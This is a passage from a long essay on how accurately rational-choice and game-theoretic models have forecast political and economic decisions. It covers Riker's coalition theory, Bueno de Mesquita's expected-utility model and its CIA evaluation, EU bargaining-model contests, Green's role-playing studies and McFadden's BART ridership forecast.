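So rules of thumb, fitted to one set of votes, predicted different votes better than farsighted maximizing did. Palfrey points out that the experiment doesn't refute farsighted voting, since the members didn't know one another's preferences and could hardly calculate how later votes would go. But Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson removed that difficulty by putting one person in a committee with four computerized voters, giving that person the computers' preferences, and explaining that the computers would follow those preferences at every stage. Shortsighted results were still more common than farsighted ones.

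Most of these results come from laboratories, where experimenters can hold everything else constant. The essay *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything* objects that in real politics most of the explanation "lurks" in the phrase "other things equal". An official who controls the agenda may also have a popular leader, a loyal party or a friendly press. The experiments show that agenda power has an effect, but a forecaster also needs to know how large that effect is compared with these other factors.

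### How many parties does a government need?

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker used rational choice theory to predict that politicians form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning, because every unnecessary partner takes a share of the rewards.

Suppose four parties have 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority. If a coalition divides ministries in proportion to seats, the party with 26 seats gets 39 percent of them by joining the largest party, but 51 percent by joining the party with 25. The party with 25 seats also gets a larger share this way than by joining the largest party. So Riker's principle predicts that these two will form a government with 51 seats and exclude the largest party.

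Real governments often don't fit Riker's prediction. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield counted European governments that formed between 1945 and 1987 in parliaments where no party had a majority. Only about four in ten were minimal winning coalitions, meaning that they had a majority but would have lost it if any member party had left. Almost as many were minority governments, and the rest included parties they didn't need for a majority. Riker's prediction was stricter than this test, because several possible coalitions can be minimal in this sense and he predicted the smallest.

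Riker had an explanation for oversized coalitions. His principle assumes that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose and that everyone has perfect information. Without perfect information, leaders who don't know whether their own members will vote with them might want some spare votes. Minority governments are a greater problem for the principle because they don't win at all in Riker's sense. They survive because other parties tolerate them, perhaps because those parties care about policy and prefer the government's policies to those of any likely replacement.

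Later theories include policy preferences, which makes them more realistic. Researchers can estimate parties' policy preferences from their election manifestos, so the revision doesn't have to be ad hoc. But anyone who had used Riker's original principle to predict which parties would govern would have been wrong more often than right. Riker was right that politicians want power, but he didn't know what else they wanted or how much weight they gave it.

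### After the argument cooled

Hindmoor (2010), in *‘Major Combat Operations Have Ended’?*, described attitudes to rational choice as a fundamental division within political science in the 1990s. He found that critics had since refined their objections and practitioners had changed how they used and defended the theory, which left more common ground and made the dispute less urgent. By 2010 some researchers were modeling voters who settle for a good enough option instead of the best one, and others were combining formal models with detailed histories of particular cases.

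This let the two sides set the dispute aside without agreeing on how often the theory's predictions had been right. Critics could accept the theory as one tool among several, and its users could concede that it didn't explain everything.

More recent disagreements are about how far the theory should extend. In a 2020 exchange, the sociologist Tibor Rutar and two of his critics, Peter Leeson and Tobias Wolbring, agreed that rationality should keep an important place in social science. They disagreed about whether it should be more than one tool among many and whether it can explain every case in which people follow a social norm.

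## How accurate was the expected-utility model used to forecast political decisions?

Green and Shapiro concentrated on American politics, so their book didn't cover the best-known attempt to forecast with rational choice theory. In the late 1970s Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, began building a computer model of political bargaining, which political scientists usually call the expected utility model. In 1981 he and two colleagues founded a company, Policon, which sold forecasts based on the model, and the CIA also used it. Its users had to say what each player wanted and then predict a decision before anyone had made it, as the framework defense of rational choice requires.

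### From three numbers to a forecast

The model's user first places the possible outcomes of a decision on a numerical scale. In one published example, ten European countries disagreed about how many years to wait before applying new emission standards to medium-sized cars. Experts then give each player three numbers: the position it currently supports, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how ready it is to drop other business and attend to the issue. In the example, Germany wanted 4 years and the United Kingdom wanted 10. They had equal influence, but Germany's salience was 80 and the UK's was 90.

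The model weights each player by its influence multiplied by its salience, then finds the median position, which has no more than half the total weight on either side. Here the median is 7 years, by a very small margin.

Each player then considers every other player in turn. Player A can challenge B, which means pressing B to adopt A's position, or leave B alone. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, gives these formulas for the original model:

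EU(challenge) = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

EU(no challenge) = Q × U(status quo) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

- **S** is the chance that B resists. The model sets it equal to B's salience, on the assumption that a player who cares little about an issue will give in.
- **P** is A's chance of winning if B resists. Every player backs whichever side is closer to its own position, and its support counts for more if it has more influence, more salience or a stronger preference. With the numbers from the emissions example, Germany has a 42 percent chance of winning against the UK.
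- **Q** is the chance that B stays where it is if A leaves it alone. Without separate evidence, the model sets this at 0.5.
- **T** is 1 if an unforced move by B would help A and 0 if it would hurt A. The model assumes that any unforced move is toward the median.

Suppose that for A, winning is worth 1, losing 0, the status quo 0.5 and a helpful move by B 0.7. B has a 0.6 chance of resisting, and A has a 0.4 chance of winning if B does. Then

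EU(challenge) = 0.6 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64

EU(no challenge) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60

so A challenges. If the experts had put B's salience at 0.8, challenging would score only 0.52 and A would leave B alone. The prediction flips when B's salience passes two thirds, so it can depend on whether an expert rates B at 60 or 70 on a 100-point scale.

B makes the same comparison, and each player also estimates the other's. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, worked out from his papers how the players then act. If both expect to gain by challenging, they clash, and either may have to move. If neither does, both stay where they are. If only A expects to gain, B moves toward A's position. For example, if A expects to gain 0.04 from a challenge and B expects to lose 0.01, B moves a quarter of the way. If B expects to lose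 at least as much as A expects to gain, B moves all the way.

A player facing several demands yields to the one that the player making it can best enforce, or, if they are equally enforceable, to the one that requires the smallest concession. Because this changes the players' positions, the model finds the new median and runs another round. The median when bargaining stops is the forecast. For the emission standards, the published result was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate a little longer. The countries had settled on 8.83 years before the analysis was published.

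The players in this model are limited maximizers. Each compares two options against one rival at a time and does not plan several rounds ahead.

### Feder's evaluation for the CIA

Stanley Feder, a political analyst who spent twenty years in American intelligence, evaluated the model in a now-declassified article for the CIA's internal journal. He reported that its forecasts were accurate about 90 percent of the time. The analysts who supplied the model's inputs made their own forecasts, which were also accurate about 90 percent of the time.

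Feder found that the model's forecasts were more precise than the analysts'. He compared forecasting to archery, where an arrow can hit the target but miss the bull's-eye. According to Bueno de Mesquita's summary of the results, the model hit the bull's-eye about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts.

So the 90 percent figure, which appears in most accounts of the model, is no evidence that it outperformed the experts. The bull's-eye figure is better evidence, but Feder also said in a 2007 magazine profile, republished by the Hoover Institution, that the analysts' forecasts were vague by comparison even when they were right. The model always produces a point on a scale, and a vague forecast can't hit a bull's-eye, so some of the model's advantage may come from making analysts' knowledge specific rather than from better foresight. That would still be useful to a government,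 but it wouldn't show that politicians maximize expected utility.

It is also hard to tell what counted as accurate. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk with the same title as his book, Bueno de Mesquita (2009) says that the model and the experts disagreed about half the time and that the model was right when they did. That would make the model's success rate about 50 percentage points higher than the experts'. But the bull's-eye rates are only 30 points apart and the 90 percent rates are equal, so these figures can't all use the same definition of "right".

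The number of cases also varies. Feder spoke of "scores of issues" that the CIA tested in real time. In his 2009 talk, Bueno de Mesquita referred to a CIA study of more than 1,200 applications and said the 90 percent figure was the CIA's claim, not his own. In his 2011 paper, he refers to more than 1,700 cases and writes that what the figure means "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

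### Were the questions hard?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied experts' political forecasts, objected that a 90 percent success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster can reach that rate by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Someone who predicts war every year will also foresee every war, but will raise many false alarms.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) lists questions that his model addressed, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and what Pakistan would do about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. These questions weren't trivial, but some of the others, such as how far Mozambique would accommodate the West, have no obvious right answer, so somebody had to judge whether the forecast was close enough. The CIA has declassified its questions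 but not the years it asked them, which makes it hard for others to repeat the scoring.

There is also no general record of how well intelligence analysts do on such questions. According to *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, the US intelligence community has never systematically evaluated the accuracy of its estimates.

*The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (Ray and Russett, 1996) describes the model as part of an emerging basis for accurate political forecasting. It cites several forecasts with firm dates. One article, about whether both Koreas would join the United Nations, appeared after the vote, but the journal's editor confirmed that he had accepted it beforehand. However, the paper notes that most of the forecasts came from the company Bueno de Mesquita had helped to found, and one of its footnotes relies on a telephone call with the chairman of a consulting firm. The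 company had a commercial interest in its reputation, so an independent list of all its forecasts, including the failures, would have been much stronger evidence.

### Rebuilding the program

Outsiders have also had trouble checking the calculation. Bueno de Mesquita's former company owns the original code. He says his publications contain enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to it. When Scholz and colleagues from Australia's defense research agency tried, they found errors and inconsistent formulas in the papers and had to guess at several steps.

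Scholz and colleagues' version reproduced most of the published charts for the emissions example, but only when they set Q at 1, meaning that an unchallenged player is certain to stay put. With Q at 0.5, the value in the 2011 paper, some countries responded differently. In the earlier example with players A and B, setting Q at 1 makes leaving B alone worth only 0.5, so A challenges whether B's chance of resisting is 0.6 or 0.8. Scholz and colleagues couldn't reproduce another published example with either value of Q.

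The median in their version also didn't settle on one value. It was 8.4 years after the first round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then fell to 7.4 before rising to 8.8 and 9.6. The same inputs could therefore give quite different predictions depending on the round at which a forecaster stopped.

Some of these problems may come from mistakes in the reconstruction. Ray and Russett mention a graduate student who had replicated the software behind an earlier set of analyses. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that a practical model needs some "arbitrary heuristic rules", for instance about when bargaining ends. He says he held them fixed in his 2011 paper's tests, which is the right way to avoid fitting the rules to the results. For the older forecasts, though, readers mostly have to trust that he chose the rules before he knew the outcome.

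### Public forecasts

A few of his forecasts are specific and public enough to check. The most famous dates from 1984, when he used the original model to predict who would lead Iran after Khomeini. He expected Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani to dominate, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. After Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

According to the magazine profile, experts on Iran had denounced the forecast, and its loudest critic later apologized. In 1984 Rafsanjani, whom the profile calls "obscure", was speaker of Iran's parliament, and Khamenei was president. A forecaster who just named the holders of high office would have had a reasonable chance of including both. The forecast was still good, because it was made five years in advance and put the two men in the right order.

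The profile also reports that in 2004 Bueno de Mesquita told the Pentagon that al-Qaeda wouldn't attack the United States before that November's election. He was correct, but the same forecast would be correct in most years. He also said that al-Qaeda's deputy leader would resurface around Thanksgiving, and a video of the deputy appeared soon after the election. This forecast was more specific, but the profile relies on Bueno de Mesquita's own account of it three years later.

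Other researchers have also used the original model. *An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR* (Özdamar, 2019) applied it to bargaining over Iran's nuclear program in December 2005, September 2006 and March 2007. The model predicted that Iran would lose international support, and Özdamar judges all three forecasts to be in line with what happened. But this is the author's own assessment, published more than a decade after the dates modeled.

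By 2009 Bueno de Mesquita was moving to a newer model that adds a fourth input, each player's willingness to compromise. That February he made forecasts about Iran for the next two years in a talk at the TED conference. He gave dates, which makes the forecasts easier to test. He said that by the end of 2009 or early 2010, Iran would settle on making enough weapons-grade fuel to show that it could, without building a bomb.

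Iran didn't build a bomb within the forecast's two years, and it still had no known bomb in July 2026, when Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026) reported that US intelligence considered the new leader more willing than his father to pursue nuclear weapons. But very few countries have ever built a bomb, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted from that alone that Iran wouldn't build one in that time. The more distinctive part of the forecast failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent that experts usually call weapons-grade.

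He also said that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was losing power while bankers, oil interests and the clerics of Qum were gaining it. Ahmadinejad did weaken, especially after a public quarrel with Khamenei in 2011, but he stayed in office until his second term ended in 2013. In an October 2009 talk, Bueno de Mesquita said his February forecast had also predicted the rise of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. The Guards don't appear in the published highlights of the February talk. Small changes like this are a good reason to score forecasts from the original text rather than the forecaster's later summary.

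The October talk went further, predicting that a pragmatic military dictatorship would replace clerical rule and that Khamenei would retire, "probably in two years", in favor of much more moderate clerics. Both predictions failed. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that Khamenei was still supreme leader when American and Israeli airstrikes killed him on February 28, 2026. His son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later. Former intelligence officials quoted by Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, think that the Revolutionary Guards may now dominate key decisions. If so, that happened seventeen years after a two-year forecast, and it followed a war that the forecast didn't anticipate.

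In the same talk, he predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 would produce a pleasant-sounding agreement with no effect. This was broadly right, since the summit ended with a non-binding accord. He says that most people expected more when he wrote the forecast for his book. But he argued in the talk that agreements joined by every country either ask for little or lack enforcement. Someone who had noticed this about earlier climate agreements could have made the same prediction without the model.

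His forecast for Iraq is harder to score because he gave neither a probability nor a date. He said that if the United States withdrew its last 50,000 troops, Sunni politicians such as Vice President Tariq al-Hashimi would grow strong enough to threaten the Shia-led government, and that there was a significant chance Iran would intervene militarily to protect it. The troops left in December 2011. Within days the government issued a warrant for Hashimi's arrest and he fled Baghdad. Iran did send military help in 2014, but against the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of northern Iraq. In *Racing Horses*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) criticize several leading forecasters of international relations for not saying when an event will happen or how uncertain they are.

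Bueno de Mesquita's frequently mentioned success in forecasting the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, came from a different theory, about how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, and not from the expected-utility model. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, he recalls telling investors in May 2010 that Mubarak faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell nine months later, and a Brotherhood candidate won the presidency in 2012.

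These cases are too few and too different to give an overall accuracy rate. But the failures show that a forecaster shouldn't assume a detailed prediction from these models has a 90 percent chance of being right.

### What did the experts contribute?

Even if Feder's bull's-eye result is sound, it doesn't show that assuming maximization made the forecasts better. The CIA's method differed from an analyst's unaided judgment in several ways. Experts answered specific questions about every player, a fixed rule combined their answers, and the model calculated who would challenge whom. Only the last step depends on the assumption that players maximize expected utility.

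The questions analysts answered to supply the model's data seem to have been useful in themselves. Feder wrote that providing data this way made it easier for analysts to avoid mistakes such as expecting the future to look like the past. Bueno de Mesquita describes a 2007 briefing in which his results on Iran's nuclear program contradicted the view of the intelligence official who had supplied the data. The official argued with him, then wrote two days later that he had realized he had only an opinion and couldn't defend it. Later that year the intelligence agencies reversed their estimate. As Bueno de Mesquita tells it, the model helped by making the official ask how he had reached his conclusion, which a different model or a skeptical colleague with a checklist might also have done.

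He stresses that he asks experts only about the present and never for a forecast. This helps, but their expectations can still affect the numbers. An expert who thinks Khamenei will win a power struggle is likely to rate his influence highly, and the model will then predict that he wins. The expert deserves some of the credit for such a forecast.

The inputs are also among the least documented parts of the method. Scholz and colleagues found no published description of how Bueno de Mesquita collects and interprets the data. Brandt and colleagues say that he doesn't report using systematic techniques for questioning experts, and that he doesn't account for the experts' uncertainty. He disputes the point about uncertainty, saying he has long rerun the model with randomly varied inputs and commonly reports a range around each forecast. Not all the inputs came from experts. For some forecasts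 in his 2009 book, he used information that his students had found on the internet. If those forecasts were as accurate as the ones based on experts' information, inside knowledge would matter less than asking the right questions, but nobody has published that comparison.

The best way to measure what the bargaining calculation adds is to give the same inputs to a simpler rule. In the emissions example, the average of the countries' positions, weighted by influence and salience, is 7.4 years. The model's forecasts of 8.35 and 9.05 were both closer to the actual 8.83, so the calculation seems to have helped in this case. But when the political scientist Christopher Achen compared forecasts for a much larger set of European Union decisions, the weighted average did about as well as the more complex models or better. If that is typical, the original model's advantage over the CIA's analysts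 came mostly from asking them good questions and combining their answers, rather than from treating politicians as maximizers.

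## How did these models do in contests with simpler methods?

Achen made that comparison in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book in which several teams of political scientists tested their models on the same decisions. In the closing chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén write that they know of no larger test of competing models of decision-making. Before this book, supporters of a model that had done badly could blame the choice of cases.

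The researchers chose 66 proposed EU laws that governments discussed in 1999 and 2000 and that had caused at least some controversy. Schneider, Finke and Bailer explain in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* that the researchers interviewed more than 150 officials and other experts who had watched the negotiations, for an hour and forty minutes on average. The experts identified 162 disputes. For each one, they put the two most extreme demands at 0 and 100, then placed the fifteen member governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on that scale. The experts also rated how much each one cared about the issue. Where possible, the researchers held the interviews before the final decision so that hindsight wouldn't affect the answers. A model's error on an issue is the distance between its prediction and the outcome.

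### An average of what everyone wants

The baseline is the average of the players' positions, weighted by influence and salience:

Prediction = Σ (position × influence × salience) / Σ (influence × salience)

Suppose three states disagree about how many millions of euros to add to a student exchange program.

| State | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
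| B | 50 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

The weighted average is (0 × 600 + 50 × 200 + 100 × 200) / 1,000 = 30, so the forecast is €30 million. A plain average would be €50 million. The weighted median, the starting point of Bueno de Mesquita's original model, would be €0 because A has more than half the total weight. The weighted average forecast implies that B and C get part of what they want even though A could outvote them. It can be calculated without assuming anything about what each state expects the others to do.

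The models it competed with were far more elaborate. Some treated lawmaking as a game played under the EU's legal rules, in which each player makes the best move available given who may propose, amend or veto. Others modeled the bargaining that goes on before the vote, and some combined the two. Bueno de Mesquita's original model was included as the "challenge model".

In Achen's chapter, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, none of the models clearly beat the weighted average. The models based purely on legal rules did worst, and mixed models did worse the more legal procedure they included. The challenge model did only slightly better than the legal ones. It had matched or narrowly beaten the weighted average in a smaller test in 1994, but Schneider and colleagues now attribute that to luck.

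Even weighting positions by influence may not have helped. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports that an unweighted average of everyone's positions was just as accurate. The contest measured influence by voting power, but Golub cites a series of studies in which governments with more votes got no closer to what they wanted than governments with fewer.

### What does a tie with an average show?

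The average's success is consistent with governments being maximizers, because maximizers might agree on it. Achen derived it from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory in which the parties choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over having no deal. The weighted average is approximately that deal if each party's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome and a breakdown in talks would be very harmful. But officials who split the difference out of habit would produce the same outcomes. So when a model only ties with the average, the tie neither supports nor refutes its assumptions about maximizing, and a forecaster could drop them without losing accuracy.

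The challenge model's loss to the average is more informative. Both used the same three kinds of information about each player, so the fault must lie in how the model calculated who would threaten whom and who would give in. After seeing the results, Schneider and colleagues suggested that EU governments rarely use such threats because they deal with one another constantly, expect to need one another's help later, and prefer a decision that everyone can accept even when the rules allow a majority to impose one. Governments that behave this way could still be maximizing over the long run.

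If a model predicts better than the average does, its additional assumptions carry some information about behavior. That wouldn't prove that people maximize, since a rule of thumb might carry the same information.

Schneider and colleagues defend the losing models as explanations, much as Dennis Chong had defended rational choice theory. An average doesn't explain why decisions end up in the middle, but a forecaster can do without that explanation.

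### Bueno de Mesquita's new model

Bueno de Mesquita (2004), in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, questioned whether the contest's data measured what each theory required, and asked whether some models suited one-off bargaining and others repeated dealings. In his 2011 paper, he retested his original model along with the newer one.

The new model's extra input, resolve, runs from 0 for a player who will accept no compromise to 100 for one who will accept any agreement. Players don't know whether a rival is a hawk, who would rather coerce than compromise, or a dove. They also don't know whether the rival would fight back if coerced. They start by giving each possibility a 50 percent chance and revise these beliefs as they bargain. In each round, every player looks one round ahead and makes the offers with the highest expected utility for itself. The program then averages the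 credible offers, weighted by influence and salience. The new model's forecast is therefore also a weighted average, but of players' offers rather than their starting positions.

These are the average errors, in points on the 100-point scale, when every player has equal influence:

| Method | All 162 issues | Nine issues with resolve data | Same nine, resolve set at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
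| New model | 22.8 | 8.9 | 22.2 |
| Weighted average | 22.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

On the full set, the new model was much better than the old one but no better than the average. Bueno de Mesquita notes that its median error was lower, 12.7 points against 14.4. He also had no resolve scores for these issues, so he had to give every player a 50.

Experts had rated resolve for the nine extra issues. With those ratings, the new model beat the average by about 3 points. Without them, it did almost twice as badly as the average. The result with the ratings is promising, and it is the only one in the paper that tests the new model with all the information it was designed to use. But there were only nine issues, and the errors of both methods varied by 8 to 10 points from issue to issue, so the 3-point lead could be chance. Nobody gave the ratings to a simpler formula, so we also can't tell whether the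 game theory helped or only the extra information did.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is too cooperative to be a fair test of a model about coercion, so he looked separately at issues that seemed more competitive. On 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, the new model's mean error was 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the average. On 111 issues that came from new laws instead of amendments, the errors were 23.4 and 23.8. But the new model did slightly worse than the average overall, so it must have done worse on the 125 issues outside the group of 37. His figures imply errors there of about 24.5 for the new model and 23.4 for the average.

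Bueno de Mesquita had a theoretical reason for singling out these groups of issues, and says he identified the 37 before running the tests. But the outcomes and the average's success in predicting them had been public for years, and a modeler who knows the answers can favor a model without meaning to. There are so many ways to divide 162 issues that some division will favor almost any model. For part of his analysis, he also kept the versions of each method that gave players equal influence, partly because these fitted the known outcomes better. With influence based on voting rules, the new model's error on all 162 issues rises to 25.8, against 23.7 for the average. If he had published his forecasts before the decisions, he would have had to make these choices without knowing which ones would help.

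His claim that the new model does better where coercion is likely could still be right. To test it, someone would have to say which upcoming decisions are competitive, then publish both methods' forecasts.

### How large are the errors that remain?

If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average. By this rough benchmark, an error of 22 points is only slightly better, though guessing 50 would do worse on the real issues if many of them ended at 0 or 100. Golub reports that the weighted average typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the legislative procedure.

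A version of the Nash bargaining solution that Schneider, Finke and Bailer published in 2010 has the best result on the 162 issues, with an average error of 19.5 points. They compared it with the median position, an easy baseline to beat with an error of 27.2, but it also did better than the 22.5 that Bueno de Mesquita reports for the weighted average. A little of the difference may come from how they filled in missing positions, which cut the median's error by almost a point. This is still the clearest success for game theory in the EU data. The weighted average assumes that players who care more about an issue get more of what they want, while the bargaining model assumes they get less because they are more eager for a deal. That both methods predict fairly well despite these opposite assumptions suggests that most of their accuracy comes from choosing something in the middle.

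The ranking also depends on how one scores the forecasts. The bargaining model with the smallest average error predicted the exact outcome on 31 of the 162 issues, while the median did so on 54. The median is always a position that some player holds, whereas a bargaining model often predicts a compromise that nobody proposed. Someone who needs to know exactly which option will win might prefer the median, but the bargaining model is better for avoiding large mistakes.

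Golub tried to improve the weighted average by finding better influence scores. A computer generated many sets of scores, kept those that predicted best, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. The errors fell for every type of decision, in one case from 19.2 points to 6.1. But in that case the computer was fitting seventeen scores to only twelve issues. For another type of decision, the best-fitting scores gave France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom no power. Golub finds such results puzzling and suggests that the formula or the data may be flawed. The results look like overfitting, and only a test on new decisions could show whether the scores measure real influence.

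In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (2022), Franchino and Mariotto ran a similar contest on 35 disputes over the EU's budget and debt rules between 1997 and 2013. The weighted average again did best, with an error of 18.5 points, and the plain average missed by 20.3. A model based on legal procedure missed by 31.4 points under the assumption that governments could comfortably keep the existing rule, but by 20.0 under the assumption that failure to agree would be very costly. The second assumption is plausible, since some of the talks took place during a debt crisis that threatened to break up the eurozone. A maximizer model's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on a single auxiliary assumption. Franchino and Mariotto caution that the procedural model is more sensitive to errors in the data, and they reached the same conclusions in *Compromises, Procedures,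 and the Costs of Failure* (2025).

Errors in the data could also have determined which model won the original contest. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argues that the experts' ratings are too imprecise to tell most of the models apart. A reply, *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013), checked this with simulated decisions and found that if governments had followed the procedural model, it would have predicted best even with very noisy data. So noise probably doesn't explain why the procedural models did so badly, though it could easily hide differences of a point or two among the best models.

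### Game theorists against students

Game theory may work unusually badly in the EU because of the EU's habit of compromise. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher (not the Donald Green of Green and Shapiro), tested game theory on a wider range of conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green 2002) used six real disputes, including a nurses' strike, a pay fight between American football players and team owners, and a steel company's argument over whether to buy new plants. Green chose cases that people were unlikely to recognize. For each dispute, everyone received the same description and the same short list of possible decisions, including the actual one.

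He compared three ways of forecasting. Game theorists predicted the decision by whatever method they thought best. Other people, mostly students, used only their judgment. In the third method, each student played someone in the dispute, then met the other characters and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. For the nurses' strike, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.

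| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

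The game theorists beat unaided judgment by 9 percentage points, but almost all of this lead came from the drug company case. In that case, the company's directors had to decide what to do about a drug when the company's interests conflicted with its customers', and the customers took no part in the discussion. Without this case, the game theorists' average falls to 28 percent and the students' to 27.

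The economist Herbert Gintis argued that people act like self-interested maximizers when they deal with strangers in a market, but often not in face-to-face dealings. Green thought this might explain the game theorists' success with the drug company. It is only one case, but it suggests that the maximizer assumption can predict very well when one side pursues its interests and no other party responds. Gintis added that ordinary economic models do well in such cases without any game theory.

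J. Scott Armstrong, an expert on forecasting, complained that the design favored the game theorists. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, he wrote that their lead over unaided judgment might not be real, and that role-playing's advantage over game theory was probably greater than Green had found. Armstrong wasn't neutral, since he had long championed role-playing and had supplied much of the data on it, but the figures without the drug company support him.

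Others objected that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. So he added three of the kinds that game theorists preferred, including an international confrontation and a takeover battle, and dropped the drug company conflict because the decision involved no interaction between the two sides. In the enlarged study, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004, published in a journal in 2005), 23 game theorists made 102 forecasts and were right 31 percent of the time. Students using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time in 357 forecasts, and students acting out the roles were right 62 percent of the time in 105. The new conflicts raised the game theorists' average by 3 points and the students' by 5.

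Game theorists who spent more time on a forecast were only slightly more accurate, so lack of effort may not explain their poor results. Those who spent more than 40 minutes were right 40 percent of the time, against 36 percent for those who spent 25 minutes or less. Those with more than ten years' experience did slightly worse than those with under five. Low effort remains possible, however, because the game theorists were unpaid volunteers, and in the first study only 21 of the 558 people Green contacted completed a questionnaire.

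A better objection is that many of the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green asked them how they had made their forecasts, and had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10 for signs of game theory. The average rating was only 2.2. Higher-rated forecasts were right slightly more often (42 percent versus 37 percent), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Green had deliberately defined game theory as whatever game theorists do with a practical forecasting problem, so his results are good evidence about whether to hire a game theorist but weaker evidence about what a carefully built model could do.

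His percentages also depend heavily on the choice of conflicts, as the drug company case shows. Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that one well-chosen example can show that a theory sometimes fails, but measuring how good an approximation it is requires a different kind of experiment. Eight hand-picked conflicts can't establish how often game theorists would be right about conflicts in general.

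Still, role-players beat game theorists in seven of eight comparisons (the two studies' averages and the six individual conflicts), usually by a wide margin. Role-playing also relied on assumptions about goals, since the instructions told players who they were and what their side wanted, but it let them react to one another. This suggests that the game theorists struggled less because they assumed people have goals than because they had to work out, alone and on paper, what several people with different goals would do to one another. AI developers can go further and run the system itself in a simulated situation.

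## Outside politics, where has maximization predicted new data?

A forecaster of political bargaining has to guess what each player wants, but economists have often tested the maximizer model in easier conditions, where they could measure much of what was at stake, such as the minutes a commuter spends on a bus or the price a bidder pays. When a critic on LessWrong challenged a defender of the model to name three accurate predictions, these economic tests were the place to look for them. The most famous candidate is a prediction about a railway.

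### Commuters and a train that wasn't running yet

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building BART, an electric rail system. Planners relied on gravity models, which assume that travel between two zones rises with the size of the zones and falls with the time or cost of the trip. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that these models gave little help in predicting the effect of a new railway. McFadden, then an economist at Berkeley, set out to predict each commuter's choice instead.

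He assumed that each way of getting to work has a utility for each commuter, made up of two parts:

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

V covers what a researcher can measure, such as the fare and the walk to the stop. ε covers everything else, such as enjoying a book on the train. The commuter picks the option with the highest U, but a researcher who can't observe ε can only give probabilities. As McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, a Spanish translation of his Nobel lecture, explains, if the ε terms are independent and all follow a distribution called type I extreme value, then the chance of choosing option *i* is

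P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(k))

where *k* runs over all the available options. Economists call this the multinomial logit model. Boltzmann rationality uses the same formula, but there the agent makes mistakes. McFadden's commuters make none, and only look random because the researcher doesn't know all their tastes. Their choices alone can't show which description is right.

McFadden's colleague Kenneth Train described the fitted model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). The team fitted it to data on 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Each extra minute of walking lowered V by 0.0689, so ten extra minutes roughly halved the odds of choosing that option (exp(−0.689) ≈ 0.50). If the walk to the bus grew by ten minutes, a commuter who had been equally likely to drive or take the bus would take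 the bus one time in three. Workers acted as if avoiding an hour of walking were worth 2.43 hours' pay.

To predict BART's share, the team described the trains by the same features as the buses and added them to the list of options. The formula allows this because the ratio of any two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. That property can also cause errors. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the new bus should take riders mainly from the red one, but the formula gives each of the three options a third of the commuters.

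McFadden reports that his team forecast a 6.3 percent share of work trips for BART, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. The official forecast was about 15 percent. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's own forecast of its 1975 ridership was 258,500, and the actual number was 131,400.

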